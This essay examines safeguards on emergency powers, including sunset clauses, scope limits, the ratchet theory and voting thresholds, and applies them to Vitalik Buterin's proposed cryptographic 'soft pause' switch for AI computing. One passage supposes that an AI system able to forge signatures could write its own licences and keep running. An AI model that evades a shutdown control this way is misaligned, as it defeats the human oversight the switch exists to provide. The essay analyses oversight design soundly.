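# Sunset clauses, narrow mandates and other limits on emergency powers, from surveillance law to AI off switches

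## Standby powers and the proposed off switch for AI computing

An emergency power is an authority to act outside the ordinary rules because of a crisis. It may let a government detain people without the usual hearing, spend money that no legislature has voted, or close banks and borders overnight. The usual justification is that ordinary procedure takes weeks, while a flood or an invasion requires a response within hours. A standby power is an authority, along with the equipment to use it, that somebody creates in advance and intends to use only in a crisis. A law that lets a minister close power stations in wartime grants an emergency power. If the state also fits every station with a remote switch years before any war, it has a standby power.

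People who distrust such powers usually accept that crises happen, but they doubt that the power will end when the crisis does or that its holders will keep to its original purpose. Lawmakers have four main safeguards against this. A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A scope limit restricts what may trigger a power, what its holders may do with it, and to whom. It guards against function creep, the gradual spread of a system to new purposes. A transparency log is a public record that accepts new entries but exposes any attempt to delete or change old ones. In an external review, a court, an inspector or another body that does not hold the power examines how the holder has used it.

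In *d/acc*, an essay on technologies that favour defence over attack, Vitalik Buterin (2025) described the capability to switch off most of the world's AI computing for a year or two, a standby power with few precedents. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. His proposal, the soft pause, would work through chips and cryptographic keys, so engineers could make it technically difficult to exceed some of its limits, whereas a statute can only forbid exceeding them. Governments have long tried to limit the duration and purpose of emergency powers, and a famous early attempt is Roman.

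### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic divided executive power between two consuls, who served for a year. In a crisis, one of them could name a dictator, who outranked every other magistrate, including the consuls. Each dictator was appointed for a stated task, such as fighting a war, putting down a sedition, holding an election while the consuls were away, or driving a ritual nail into the wall of Jupiter's temple to ward off plague. The *Timeline of the Roman Dictatorship*, a companion to the historian Mark Wilson's book *Dictator*, lists 85 or more uses of the office over three centuries.

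The traditional account of the Roman dictatorship also includes a six-month time limit. The historian Livy, in *Ab urbe condita* (1912 translation), writes that Cincinnatus resigned on the sixteenth day, though he could have remained dictator for six months. But Livy also writes that after the fighting ended, Cincinnatus stayed in office for the trial of Marcus Volscius, whose testimony had helped drive Cincinnatus's son into exile. The tribunes might otherwise have obstructed the trial, but they were too afraid of a dictator to try.

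According to the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review*'s 2022 review of *Dictator*, Wilson doubts that six months was ever a firm limit for Roman dictators. He finds some who stayed longer, and argues that Sulla would hardly have risked the validity of all his acts by breaking a known limit. In practice, the limit was the task. A dictator resigned when he had finished it, and in only one of the 66 cases in the review did he try to stay past his mandate. But mandates could grow. A dictator appointed to fight one campaign might be given another, or stay to hold elections or pass laws.

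Wilson attributes this obedience to the dictator's isolation. The dictator stood alone before the whole community, without an army personally loyal to him, though the reviewer is less sure about the army. For example, Lucius Manlius Capitolinus was appointed in 363 BC to drive the nail, but began raising troops for a war against a neighbouring people instead. He had to resign before he could march, and he faced prosecution the following year.

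The Roman dictatorship went unused for some 120 years after the war with Hannibal. When Sulla revived it in 82 BC, his task was to write laws and put the state in order, a job with no obvious end, though he did eventually resign. Julius Caesar held the dictatorship for eleven days in 49 BC. He received it for ten years in 46, and with no time limit early in 44. Earlier dictators had been restrained by customs, which need to be practised to last, and by Sulla's day nobody alive had seen a dictator take office and leave it. This precedent is a problem for a standby power, which ideally goes unused for as long as possible.

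### Signatures, keys and licences

In Buterin's scheme, a digital signature serves the same function as the consul's nomination. A digital signature is a string of digits that shows who approved a message. The signer first generates two linked numbers: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. A signing procedure produces the signature from the message and the private key. A checking procedure then uses the public key to test the signature against the message. The check passes only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that message, so changing even one character makes it fail.

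An authorization key is the private key used to sign permission for chips to run. The manufacturer puts the matching public key inside each chip, where the owner cannot alter it. A licence is a signed permission with a limit on either time or amount of use. For example, a chip with a licence that lasts until midnight on Sunday checks the signature, compares the date with its clock and works normally until then. On Monday it needs a new licence. If none has arrived, a fail-closed chip stops, while a fail-open chip keeps running. The holder of the key can therefore stop fail-closed chips without sending an order, simply by not issuing new licences.

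How selective the switch can be depends on what the licence contains. If it includes a chip's serial number, the key holder can renew the licences for one company's chips and let another's lapse. If it contains only a date, the same licence works in every chip, and anyone who has it can pass it on to everyone else. If a chip requires signatures from several bodies, neither a thief who steals one key nor a single body acting alone can keep it running.

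All of this depends on nobody being able to work out a private key from the public one. *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports Buterin's own warning in October 2026 that advances in AI could weaken the cryptography behind digital assets and private communications. This would be serious for an off switch because an AI system able to forge signatures could write its own licences, and it would do so in exactly the emergency the switch was meant for. A broken signature scheme is also harder to replace when the public key is permanently fixed in millions of chips.

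### The soft pause

Buterin offers the soft pause as a fallback. A year earlier, he had argued for speeding up defensive technologies such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software. Critics concerned with AI safety replied that there was no time, because superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might be about six years away. So he asked what regulation he would support if the risk were high and superintelligent AI were perhaps five years away.

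He was wary of the regulations being proposed. California's SB-1047 bill used a training cost threshold of $100 million to identify the most powerful models, but the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 then matched the leading models of the time for $6 million. He also expected any government to exempt its own military, though he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. His first preference was legal liability for harm, but he would choose the soft pause if he became convinced that something more forceful was necessary.

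The goal of Buterin's proposed off switch is to be able to cut the computing power available worldwide by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical period, so that people have time to prepare. He mentions simpler ways to support a pause, such as registering hardware and verifying its location, and then sketches a cryptographic one. Manufacturers would fit new industrial-scale AI hardware with a trusted chip that would need a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them not affiliated with a military. If any signature were missing, the hardware would stop.

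The signatures would be the same for every device, so nobody could authorize one machine without authorizing the rest. The chip could also require a zero-knowledge proof (one that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else) that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain. This would prevent the bodies from privately licensing a favoured user.

Hardware inside the scheme either runs or stops, rather than slowing by a percentage. The 1 to 10 percent of computing that continues during a pause would be whatever lies outside the scheme, including home computers. The switch would not work fully at first, because older hardware has no trusted chip. A 90 percent cut would become possible only once equipment with the chip made up 90 percent of the world's computing power.

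Buterin's main argument for the switch as a standby power is that merely having it would do developers little harm until the critical moment. This seems right for an ordinary week, when the only burden is fetching three short strings of digits. But the argument also depends on signatures rarely failing to arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that each body independently fails to deliver its signature in one week out of a thousand, because of a strike, a cyberattack or a lost key. With three signatures a week, there are 156 chances of failure in a year, and the probability of at least one unintended stoppage is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶, or about 14 percent. Spare keys and grace periods would lower this figure but make the switch slower.

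The three-out-of-three rule also gives each body a weekly veto over most of the world's AI computing. A body could use this veto to seek a concession from the other two, or from the industry, without declaring an emergency.

Second, Buterin claims that it would be hard to exempt particular users. Because the same signature would work on every device, it could not include an exception for the armed forces, as a law ordering a shutdown could. Random inspections could confirm that the hardware complies. This is the strongest part of the proposal, and it distinguishes the proposal from export controls, which limit only the other side's chips, and from the plan of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI strategy who wants the United States to win a decisive lead and then essentially force limits on China. Buterin would rather limit everyone equally. But the guarantee covers only machines that contain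 the trusted chip. A state that can produce AI hardware without the chip could exempt itself, and inspectors would have to find that hardware, quite possibly on a military base.

Buterin thinks the nuisance of going online every week for a signature would create strong pressure against extending the requirement to consumer devices. That is a weak barrier, since most phones and laptops are online every day. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now, and he concludes that a hardware pause can only be a stopgap while people build better defences. An official in charge of the switch might conclude from the same forecast that laptops need the trusted chip as well.

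Buterin also thinks the switch would stay useful longer than rules about training costs, because the quality of AI has depended on computing power through several generations of the technology. Cutting that power by a factor of 10 to 100 could therefore decide a fast struggle between a runaway system and the people trying to stop it.

Buterin has kept to the idea. In December 2025 the US senator Bernie Sanders endorsed a national moratorium on building data centers (Davidson 2025, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*). Buterin replied on the social network X that a better option would be a pause button that could cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent if the risks became more acute, according to Asianet Newsable. Others had already drawn up fuller plans for such a button, including Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*.

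In the 2025 essay, Buterin has in mind a pause of one to two years, but nothing in the mechanism enforces that limit. After two years without signatures, the hardware would stay off until all three bodies agreed to sign, so any one of them could prolong the pause by refusing. The arrangement as a whole has no end date either, because the trusted chips would require signatures every week for as long as they lasted. The design puts an expiry date on the permission to compute, which lapses every seven days, when it should put one on the power to withhold that permission. The trigger is also loose. Buterin refers to warning signs that near-superintelligent AI is starting to risk catastrophic damage, but does not say who would judge the signs or which bodies would hold the keys.

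Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects to a plan under which well-meaning AI companies race to reach the most dangerous systems first. He draws on a distinction by the blogger Scott Alexander, that logical debate works better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for anybody. Like violence, an off switch works equally well for anybody, since withheld signatures stop the chips whether the signers fear a catastrophe or want a concession. Only the rules and institutions around the keys can separate these uses, so the case for building the switch depends on what would keep it from becoming a means of routine control.

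## How a temporary power becomes a routine one

Suppose a law lets an energy minister close petrol stations for up to thirty days during a fuel shortage. This power can grow in five ways. The minister can extend it by renewing the order every month for three years. The minister can also use it for a new purpose, such as breaking a lorry drivers' strike. It can pass to new users, perhaps mayors or the army. Its trigger can weaken until a forecast of a shortage is enough. Or parliament can write the power into a permanent energy statute, so that no emergency is needed to use it.

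A safeguard that blocks one route may leave the others open. A strict thirty-day limit, for example, would not stop the minister from using the power to break a strike on day two. It therefore helps to measure separately how far the power has moved along each route from what the legislature originally allowed.

### Measuring the growth of a power

Duration is the easiest to measure. A researcher counts the days a power was in force, including renewals, and compares the total with the original limit. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 emergency declarations and classed 115, about 13 percent, as unlawful. The 115 include emergencies that outlasted the constitutional maximum, but also ones that governments declared or conducted improperly. The count also leaves out long emergencies that a legislature approved. Egypt's lasted from 1981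 until 2012, according to Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely*, and its parliament repeatedly renewed it. *Permanent Emergency*, an essay on constitutional design, blames drafters who gave far more attention to how emergencies begin than to how they must end.

Changes of purpose take more work to detect, because someone has to read every order and decide whether it concerns the declared crisis. In *Emergencies*, the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) cite a count of 292 decrees that the presidents of Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru issued under states of emergency between 2000 and 2010. Measuring changes of purpose would require knowing what share of those decrees concerned the crisis that had been declared, such as a flood or riot.

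A yearly list of the bodies entitled to use an emergency power can reveal new users. During the Covid pandemic, for example, an amendment in Egypt allowed military courts to investigate any case that an officer discovered.

The trigger for an emergency power can weaken in the legal text or in how officials apply it. Researchers can measure changes in the text by counting the permitted grounds for an emergency. *Contracting for Catastrophe* reports that about 70 percent of countries had emergency clauses in their constitutions at the end of the Second World War and about 90 percent by 2000, and that the list of permitted grounds kept growing. Rooney (2019), in *Emergency powers in democratic states*, coded the formal emergency rules of democracies from 1800 to 2012. But officials can also start accepting weaker cases without any change to the text, so researchers should record how severe each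 triggering event was.

It is easy to miss when emergency rules are absorbed into ordinary law, because the emergency may end on time while the rules stay. The Global Campus of Human Rights, a network of universities, warned of this "normalisation" as European states were leaving the pandemic, pointing to the history of counter-terrorism measures. A reasonable measure of normalisation is the share of emergency rules still in force two years after the emergency formally ended.

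### Function creep

Any of these changes can happen openly, by a vote, or without anyone quite deciding on it. Scholars of technology often write about function creep without defining it. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops asked why a system's gradual expansion should be a concern and why people use the phrase as an accusation. He defined function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's ...".

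A system's proper activity is what people understand it to be for. A transformative change makes it a different kind of system, whereas an ordinary extension gives it more of the same work. People don't notice the transformation because each step looks like a small addition to the last, so they have no occasion to argue about it. Koops thinks that calling something function creep is a way of demanding that argument.

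A health ministry might build a database to trace infections. If parliament then debates and passes a bill to open it to detectives, the change is openly decided, even if it is a bad one. But the ministry might instead answer one police request about a missing patient, then several about witnesses, and two years later send detectives a daily feed. The database would then be a police tool, but nobody could say when anyone chose to make it one. A practical test is whether opponents had a decision to object to before the change took effect.

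Even an open vote may come too soon. CIDOB (2024), a research centre in Barcelona, recommends that democracies approve permanent changes only after normal politics has resumed. A parliament that votes openly in the second week of a crisis meets Koops's standard but not CIDOB's.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argues that people should expect function creep rather than treat it as an exception, because the possibility of adding functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. This seems right as advice to designers. If a licence server for AI chips can identify individual owners, designers would be prudent to assume that someone will eventually want to use it against one of them, whatever its founding document permits.

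### The ratchet

Function creep describes how a change can escape notice, so it does not explain why powers that everyone noticed, such as wartime controls, outlive the crisis. The economic historian Robert Higgs offered an explanation in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a study of the growth of American government.

Higgs studies the scope of a government's authority over economic decisions, which can grow even when its budget doesn't, and vice versa. For example, a state gains authority when it drafts soldiers, whereas hiring more of them at market wages increases its spending. In a passage from the book that Lanke (2014) quotes, Higgs divides a crisis into five stages: normality, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normality. He claims that the government's authority does shrink during retrenchment, but not all the way back to its level before the crisis.

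Higgs assumes that government was growing anyway, so he counts the retreat after a crisis as incomplete if government remains larger than it would have been without the crisis. Suppose an index of government authority stands at 100 and grows by 2 percent a year. A war pushes it to 150, and five years after the war began it has fallen back to 120. Without the war it would have been about 110. The extra 10 points count as a ratchet only if they persist. If growth then slowed until the index was back where it would have been without the war, the war would have had no permanent effect.

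Higgs attributes the expansion to the public's demand for quick action with little consultation in a crisis. This gives officials more discretion, and they have a reason to prefer commands to taxes, because people can see what they pay in tax but few can work out what a draft or a price control costs them. A compute pause would hide much of its cost in the same way. The owners of idle data centres would see their losses, but nobody receives a bill for research that did not happen.

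Higgs argues that government power only partly recedes after a crisis, in part because agencies and their clients resist cuts. He thinks this explanation is insufficient, because courts also change their reading of the constitution and legislatures keep new laws that no agency depends on. He therefore adds a change in beliefs. People who live under emergency controls find that elections still take place and churches stay open, and they discount the earlier warnings. Officials get better at running the controls, and some businesses profit from them. By the time the crisis ends, a measure that once seemed a necessary evil has become tolerable, and people carry that attitude into the next crisis. Hall (2025) describes an extension of the model to "compounded" crises, in which several real or perceived emergencies overlap, as in the expansion of the American nuclear arsenal.

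The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that any of this amounts to a general rule. They criticised the ratchet theory in their article *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) and again in their book *Terror in the Balance* (2007), which argues that judges should largely defer to the government in emergencies. A real ratchet has a part that stops the wheel turning back, and Posner and Vermeule ask what plays this role in politics. They also ask why voters and legislators who could expand a power during a crisis could not reduce it afterwards, and why rational people would keep handing over powers that never came back. The 2003 article also considers a possible "libertarian ratchet", in which liberties accumulate instead.

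Posner and Vermeule also question whether lasting growth is bad. Their *Emergencies and Political Change*, a reply to the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, argues that permanent change after an emergency can be an improvement. Vermeule (2008) proposes asking whether the executive receives more new authority than rational legislators would provide. By this standard, a power can double without growing too much.

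Higgs's best answer to *Terror in the Balance* is in the account of beliefs he had published twenty years earlier. During a crisis, officials and citizens learn how to make controls work, but they learn almost nothing about how things would have gone without them, because nobody is trying that. This gives people a reason to add controls more readily than they remove them. It also explains why rational people might consent each time, since each generation judges the next step by its own experience.

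The ratchet is not universal, and Higgs did not think it had to be. He accepted that a backlash was possible and left it to historians to find out which force had prevailed. Experience of emergency powers can also turn the public against them. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) notes that past abuse has made states of emergency extremely unpopular in India and Argentina, which may be why neither government declared one against Covid. Even without a declaration, India's government imposed a national lockdown by executive decree, and Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees.

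### States of emergency and democratic decline

Cross-national statistics can show whether such cases are typical. The best-known estimate is from Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), which studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The first version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59 percent for the same number of countries and the same period, so the size of the effect depends noticeably on the analysis.

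*Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) describes an analysis that combined ratings of democratic decline with two sources on declared emergencies, and allowed for other influences such as economic development and inequality. The ratings came from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem), which draws on more than 3,000 country experts and had recorded 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown. Of the democracies in which an emergency coincided with significant decline, 86 percent eventually collapsed.

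The 75 percent is a relative increase. If a democracy had, say, a 2 percent chance of starting to erode in a given year, an emergency would raise it to 3.5 percent, so most emergencies would still pass without a decline.

A more serious difficulty is that governments choose when to declare emergencies, and a leader who already wants to weaken the courts has more reason to declare one. Hungary's parliament gave Viktor Orbán indefinite rule by decree in March 2020, but the Israel Democracy Institute dates the country's rapid slide towards autocracy from 2010, so the emergency cannot have caused the first ten years of it. Events can also cause both the declaration and the decline. Bjørnskov and Voigt's book *State of Emergency* (2024) reports that emergencies over political turmoil are more likely during an economic crisis, which may endanger a democracy by itself. Lührmann and Rooney recognised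 the problem in the first version of their paper, which called emergencies a potential symptom of a seriously ill democracy.

One way around this problem is to study natural disasters, because governments can't choose when they happen. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt used up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on how much power it gives the executive in an emergency, for example to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press. They then compared deaths in disasters, controlling for the number of people affected, national income, the form of government and other factors.

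Countries with more generous emergency clauses in their constitutions had more deaths from disasters. The coefficient on the score was 0.807, with deaths measured as a natural logarithm, so a country scoring one standard deviation (0.183 points) higher would expect about 16 percent more deaths (e^(0.807 × 0.183) ≈ 1.16). Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Yet they found no significant effect of actually declaring an emergency, where a pretext should matter most, though their estimate was imprecise. Their comparison also relies heavily on differences between countries, and generous emergency clauses may simply be common where governments are bad at disaster relief. They also conclude that human rights suffer more where emergencies are easier to declare, but the interaction terms for both rights indices in their main results are not statistically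 significant.

The pandemic allowed another comparison, because one virus reached almost every country within months. By May 10, 2020, 99 governments had declared an emergency. In *This time is different?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt followed 158 countries day by day and found that governments were more likely to declare an emergency if doing so gave them more power. Governments with more recorded infections were also more likely to declare one, although Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that the epidemic's severity was irrelevant. They also collected 132 actions against journalists, including arrests and new restrictions on reporting. Governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to take such actions than those that had not. Among autocracies, however, 52 percent of those with generous emergency provisions arrested journalists, against 16 percent of those with meagre ones.

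In their newest study, *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful pandemic emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that better rule of law and more permissive emergency provisions both raised the risk. In the earlier set of 853 declarations, autocracies were more likely to act unlawfully. Democracies may have more rules to break, so a count of violations partly measures how demanding the rules are.

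Early in the pandemic, V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* listed 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*, which reviewed the evidence more than two years after the outbreak, reports that the pandemic did not lead to further autocratization in 2020 and had only a limited effect on the global trend in 2021. Several studies did find that it deepened existing democratic deficits. If emergencies by themselves made democracies 75 percent more likely to erode, 99 declarations should probably have had a clearer effect. Selection therefore seems to account for a substantial part of the original estimate, and emergencies seem most dangerous where a government was already testing the limits on its power. The estimate could also be biased downward, because a study of declared emergencies counts India's lockdown by decree as a non-emergency.

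The most direct test of the ratchet is how quickly countries recover after an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, tracked institutional quality and civil liberties across 850 emergencies. A fair share of countries returned to their earlier levels very rapidly, which is evidence against a ratchet that always holds. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power, and in some countries it may never have happened in practice. Selection could contribute to this pattern too, since strong executives may write themselves generous clauses. Still, the result is a reason for designers of a standby power to limit how much authority it grants, as well as how long it lasts. That applies to the soft pause, which would give its key holders control of most of the world's AI computing.

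## How a sunset clause works

A power with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it, whereas a permanent power continues until the legislature repeals it. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) points out that this default is the only formal difference between permanent and temporary laws. The default matters a great deal in practice because passing any law is slow and difficult, and a sunset clause shifts that work from the power's opponents to its supporters.

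In 1789 the First Congress debated James Madison's proposal to put an end date on a law taxing imports. Some members thought an end date unnecessary, since a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry argued that without one, the president or a single house could block the repeal. Congress adopted Madison's proposal.

### Counting the votes

In a hypothetical legislature with 100 seats, passing a bill takes 51 votes and overriding the executive's veto takes 67. The executive wants to keep a power to detain suspects without trial. If the power is permanent, its opponents need 67 votes to repeal it, because the executive will veto the repeal, so 34 supporters are enough to save it. If the power is about to expire under a sunset clause, its supporters need 51 votes to renew it.

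The sunset changes the result only when the power has between 34 and 50 supporters. With more, the power survives with or without a sunset, and with fewer it ends either way. Just after an attack, support is likely to be well above that range, so a vote held too soon will probably change nothing.

The range of support in which a sunset changes the result is different if the executive opposes the power. Suppose a new president has promised to end detention without trial. Opponents can repeal a permanent power with 51 votes, so it needs 50 supporters to survive. Renewing an expiring power over the president's veto would take 67. The sunset therefore changes the result when support is between 50 and 66.

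Real legislatures add further hurdles to renewal. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, notes that half of the US House of Representatives can block a renewal even if the Senate supports it. In the Senate, ending a filibuster (a debate prolonged to prevent a vote) takes 60 of the 100 members. Lauenroth concludes that 40 senators could block a renewal, though it actually takes 41.

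Lauenroth also argues that a sunset lets a simple majority rewrite a power as well as end it. If 51 legislators attach a ban on detaining journalists to the renewal, the executive must accept the ban or lose the whole power. Adding the same ban to a permanent power would take 67 votes. But the majority has this leverage only if the executive fears a lapse more than the legislators do. A president who expects voters to blame the legislature for the next attack can threaten a veto and wait for the majority to drop the ban.

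### Dates, events and reviews

The simplest sunset is a fixed date. *Myth v. Fact*, a briefing by the American advocacy group Human Rights First, counts ten earlier US authorizations of military force with end dates, including 18 months for Lebanon in 1983 and about five months for Somalia in 1993. The choice of date affects how people behave beforehand. Gersen argues that opponents of a three-year law have little reason to attack it in its second year, because blocking its renewal will be easier than repealing it. A short sunset can therefore protect a power from challenge until it expires. With a ten-year sunset, everyone behaves at first as if the law were permanent.

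Legislators can also renew a power repeatedly for short periods. This gives opponents frequent chances to end it, but the votes can become routine. France's state of emergency after the Paris attacks of 2015 was meant to last 12 days, but according to Temple University, renewals extended it until 2017. Short terms also disrupt the agencies that use the power. The Lawfare article *The Virtue of Sunsets?* describes how American intelligence agencies must prepare to lose a tool each time a renewal is left to the last minute, and how they shut down programmes in 2008 and 2015. Gupta, in *FISA 702 doesn't need brinkmanship*, warned Congress against a third short extension of Section 702, which allows surveillance of foreigners abroad.

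A sunset clause can also end a power when some event occurs. For example, *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) quotes an American Covid law with a provision that applied "during the national emergency". This spares legislators from guessing how long a crisis will last, but somebody has to declare it over. If that is the executive, the sunset may achieve very little. An executive who refuses to declare the emergency over can veto any law the legislature passes to end it, and 34 senators are again enough to uphold the veto and keep the power in force.

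Underhill and Ayres also describe a conditional sunset, in which a power lapses unless an evaluation finds that it works. A favourable evaluation might only allow the legislature to renew the power, so supporters would still need a majority. Or it might extend the power automatically, which would let whoever writes the evaluation largely decide whether the power continues.

A review without expiry is weaker than any of these. The legislature orders a report or a debate after, say, two years, but the power continues regardless of the findings, and opponents still need 67 votes to end it against the executive's wishes. Expiry without a proper review also has a weakness. In *Approach with Caution*, Molloy (2021) argues from the Covid pandemic that such clauses can help governments obtain emergency powers without preventing those powers from becoming normal.

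By the early 1980s, 36 American states had laws that would close government agencies unless legislators reviewed and renewed them. According to a 1990 survey cited by Underhill and Ayres, twelve states later gave up the reviews, for reasons that included their cost and intensive lobbying. The remaining sunsets may still have helped. Jones and Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* associates agency sunsets with fairly consistent gains, though these vary between states. It finds that sunsets work best when people believe the threat of expiry and when renewal is an active choice.

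A grandfather clause can extend a power beyond its end date. Suppose a law allows wiretap orders lasting a year and expires on 31 December. If orders signed before that date stay valid, a judge can sign one on 30 December and the police can listen for almost another year. A broader clause might let the police seek new orders in any investigation that began before the deadline. The power would then remain available until the last of those investigations ended, and officials would have a reason to open as many as possible in December. Anyone assessing a sunset clause therefore needs to know when the last action under the power must stop, which may be years after the date in the law.

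### Ackerman's rising majorities

In all these variants, a determined majority can keep renewing a power forever. In *The Emergency Constitution*, an article about detention after terrorist attacks, the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed requiring progressively larger majorities for renewal. The executive could act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting and for two weeks at most if it is not. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60 percent of the legislature, the two months after that 70 percent, and every further two months 80 percent.

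The 80 percent stage would begin between six and seven and a half months after the emergency started. From then on, the power would lapse even if 79 members of the 100-seat legislature supported it. An ordinary sunset changes the result only when 34–50 members support the power, and Ackerman's rule widens that range to 34–79.

Ackerman gives several reasons for the rising thresholds. Detention for a year disrupts a life far more than detention for a week, so keeping the power should require wider agreement as time passes. A government could also use an emergency to win an election by telling voters that patriots must support the government, but this is harder if the emergency depends on the opposition's votes. An executive who will soon need those votes also has a reason to use the power gently.

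The thresholds also help legislators who dislike the emergency but fear looking weak. They can vote for it at first, when it would pass without them, and vote against it later, once they have a record of being tough on terrorism. Ackerman imagines a vote of 79 to 21 ending the emergency.

The government might try to avoid the rising threshold by letting the emergency lapse and declaring a new one the next day with 51 percent. Ackerman prevents this by lowering the threshold as slowly as it rose. If the emergency lapses at the 80 percent stage, a new one needs 80 percent at first, 70 percent after two months, then 60 and eventually 50. Opposition parties would also hold most seats on the committees overseeing the emergency, with immediate access to all documents, because officials would be tempted to hide their mistakes from the people whose votes they need.

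Ackerman's plan works best when the danger fades, as it often does after a single attack. He accepts that repeated, devastating attacks could keep support above 80 percent. A long AI pause might be necessary, but if it were working, its supporters might have no disaster to point to. Under Ackerman's timetable, a two-year soft pause would have to win nine votes in a row at 80 percent. So the thresholds for a compute pause should probably rise more slowly, though this would let a mistaken pause last longer.

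### Vetoes in the Security Council

Sunsets have a harsher effect in an international body where individual states hold vetoes. A substantive decision of the United Nations Security Council needs nine votes from its fifteen members and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. If the Council imposes sanctions with no end date, lifting them takes a new resolution, so any one of these five permanent members can keep them in force even if the other fourteen members want to end them. Lawyers call this a reverse veto. If the sanctions have an end date, renewing them takes a new resolution, and any one of the five can make them lapse by vetoing it.

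The UN Security Council's sanctions on North Korea had no end date, but the panel of experts that investigated violations needed a new mandate every year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, although thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April, but the sanctions stayed in force. An AI agreement could repeat this mistake if its pause power were permanent but the body reviewing that power needed regular renewal.

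Any one of the three signing bodies in Buterin's soft pause could prevent the pause from ending. If the agreement instead ended every pause after six months unless all three bodies voted to extend it, any one body could restart the world's AI computing against the wishes of the other two. Designers who insist on unanimity must choose between letting one body prolong a pause and letting one body end it. Allowing two of the three bodies to decide would avoid that choice, but a major power might refuse to join an arrangement in which the others can outvote it.

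### Whether sunsets restrain anyone

Supporters of sunset clauses expect them to make it easier for legislators to end a power and to improve their decisions at renewal. Alexander Hamilton defended the American constitution's two-year limit on army funding by arguing that Congress would regularly have to consider whether to keep an army, and that the opposition party would alert the public to any abuse.

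Gersen develops Hamilton's argument. Legislators know more at the renewal date than they did when they passed the law, so they should be more likely to choose well. People also tend to overestimate dangers that are recent and vivid, and a temporary law delays the long-term commitment until some of the fear has passed. Groups that lobby for a law also have more reason to be honest if they must return to the same legislators for a renewal. Investors use a similar method when they fund a new company in stages, keeping the option to stop.

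This is less useful for a standby power. If nobody has used an AI off switch by its renewal date, legislators will have no record of its use to examine. They could still learn from drills, the cost of fitting the chips and changes in AI itself. But they would know little about how the key holders behave in a crisis, which is what opponents would most want to know.

Even when good information exists, legislators may ignore it. In Gersen's example, Congress extended a tax credit for employers who hired disadvantaged workers and made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no influence on hiring. But Congress let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992, and Gersen concludes that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination is the norm. Kysar (2011) is more sceptical and denies that sunsets tend to give lawmakers better information or more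 flexibility. For counterterrorism laws, Underhill and Ayres cite a 2010 study by the political scientist John Finn, who found modest benefits for deliberation and noted that renewal debates need not be public.

*The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (Berman, 2013) argues that sunsets make matters worse, because legislators who worry about a harsh law accept it as temporary, and the sunset then fails to correct it. Berman argues that it fails because supporters of sunsets make wrong assumptions about how the world will have changed by the expiry date and underestimate the president's influence over counterterrorism policy.

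A formula Gersen uses for the benefits of a law can show why a worried legislator might accept such a bargain. Suppose a law does an amount of harm v every year, and the legislator values each year's harm at 95 percent of the previous year's. If the law is permanent, the total harm is v + 0.95v + 0.95²v + …, or 20v. If it ends after four years, the total is only about 3.7v, so the sunset seems to remove 81 percent of the harm. But suppose the law has a 90 percent chance of renewal every four years. The expected harm is then 3.7v / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95⁴), or about 13.9v, so the sunset removes only 30 percent of the harm, and a legislator who assumes the law will end on schedule will concede too much in exchange for it.

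There is some evidence that sunsets help bills pass. Underhill and Ayres report a study by Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel of 1,025 bills, randomly chosen from those introduced in the 2007 to 2009 US Congress. About 13 percent of the bills with time limits became law, compared with 5 percent of the permanent ones. However, the two groups may differ in other ways. Spending bills, for instance, often have end dates, and Congress has to pass many of them every year. Fagan and Bilgel also used a statistical model to estimate that adding a sunset to a bill without other time limits raised its probability of passing by about 60 percent.

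Underhill and Ayres ran an experiment in 2019 with 1,639 American adults to isolate the effect of the clause. Each read a proposed law on drug overdoses or on the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The law had a fixed sunset, a conditional sunset or none, and its slant was liberal, conservative or neutral. Sunsets did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws, but had no similar effect on conservatives' support for liberal laws. This only partly supports Berman, because the participants were not legislators and were not reacting to an attack.

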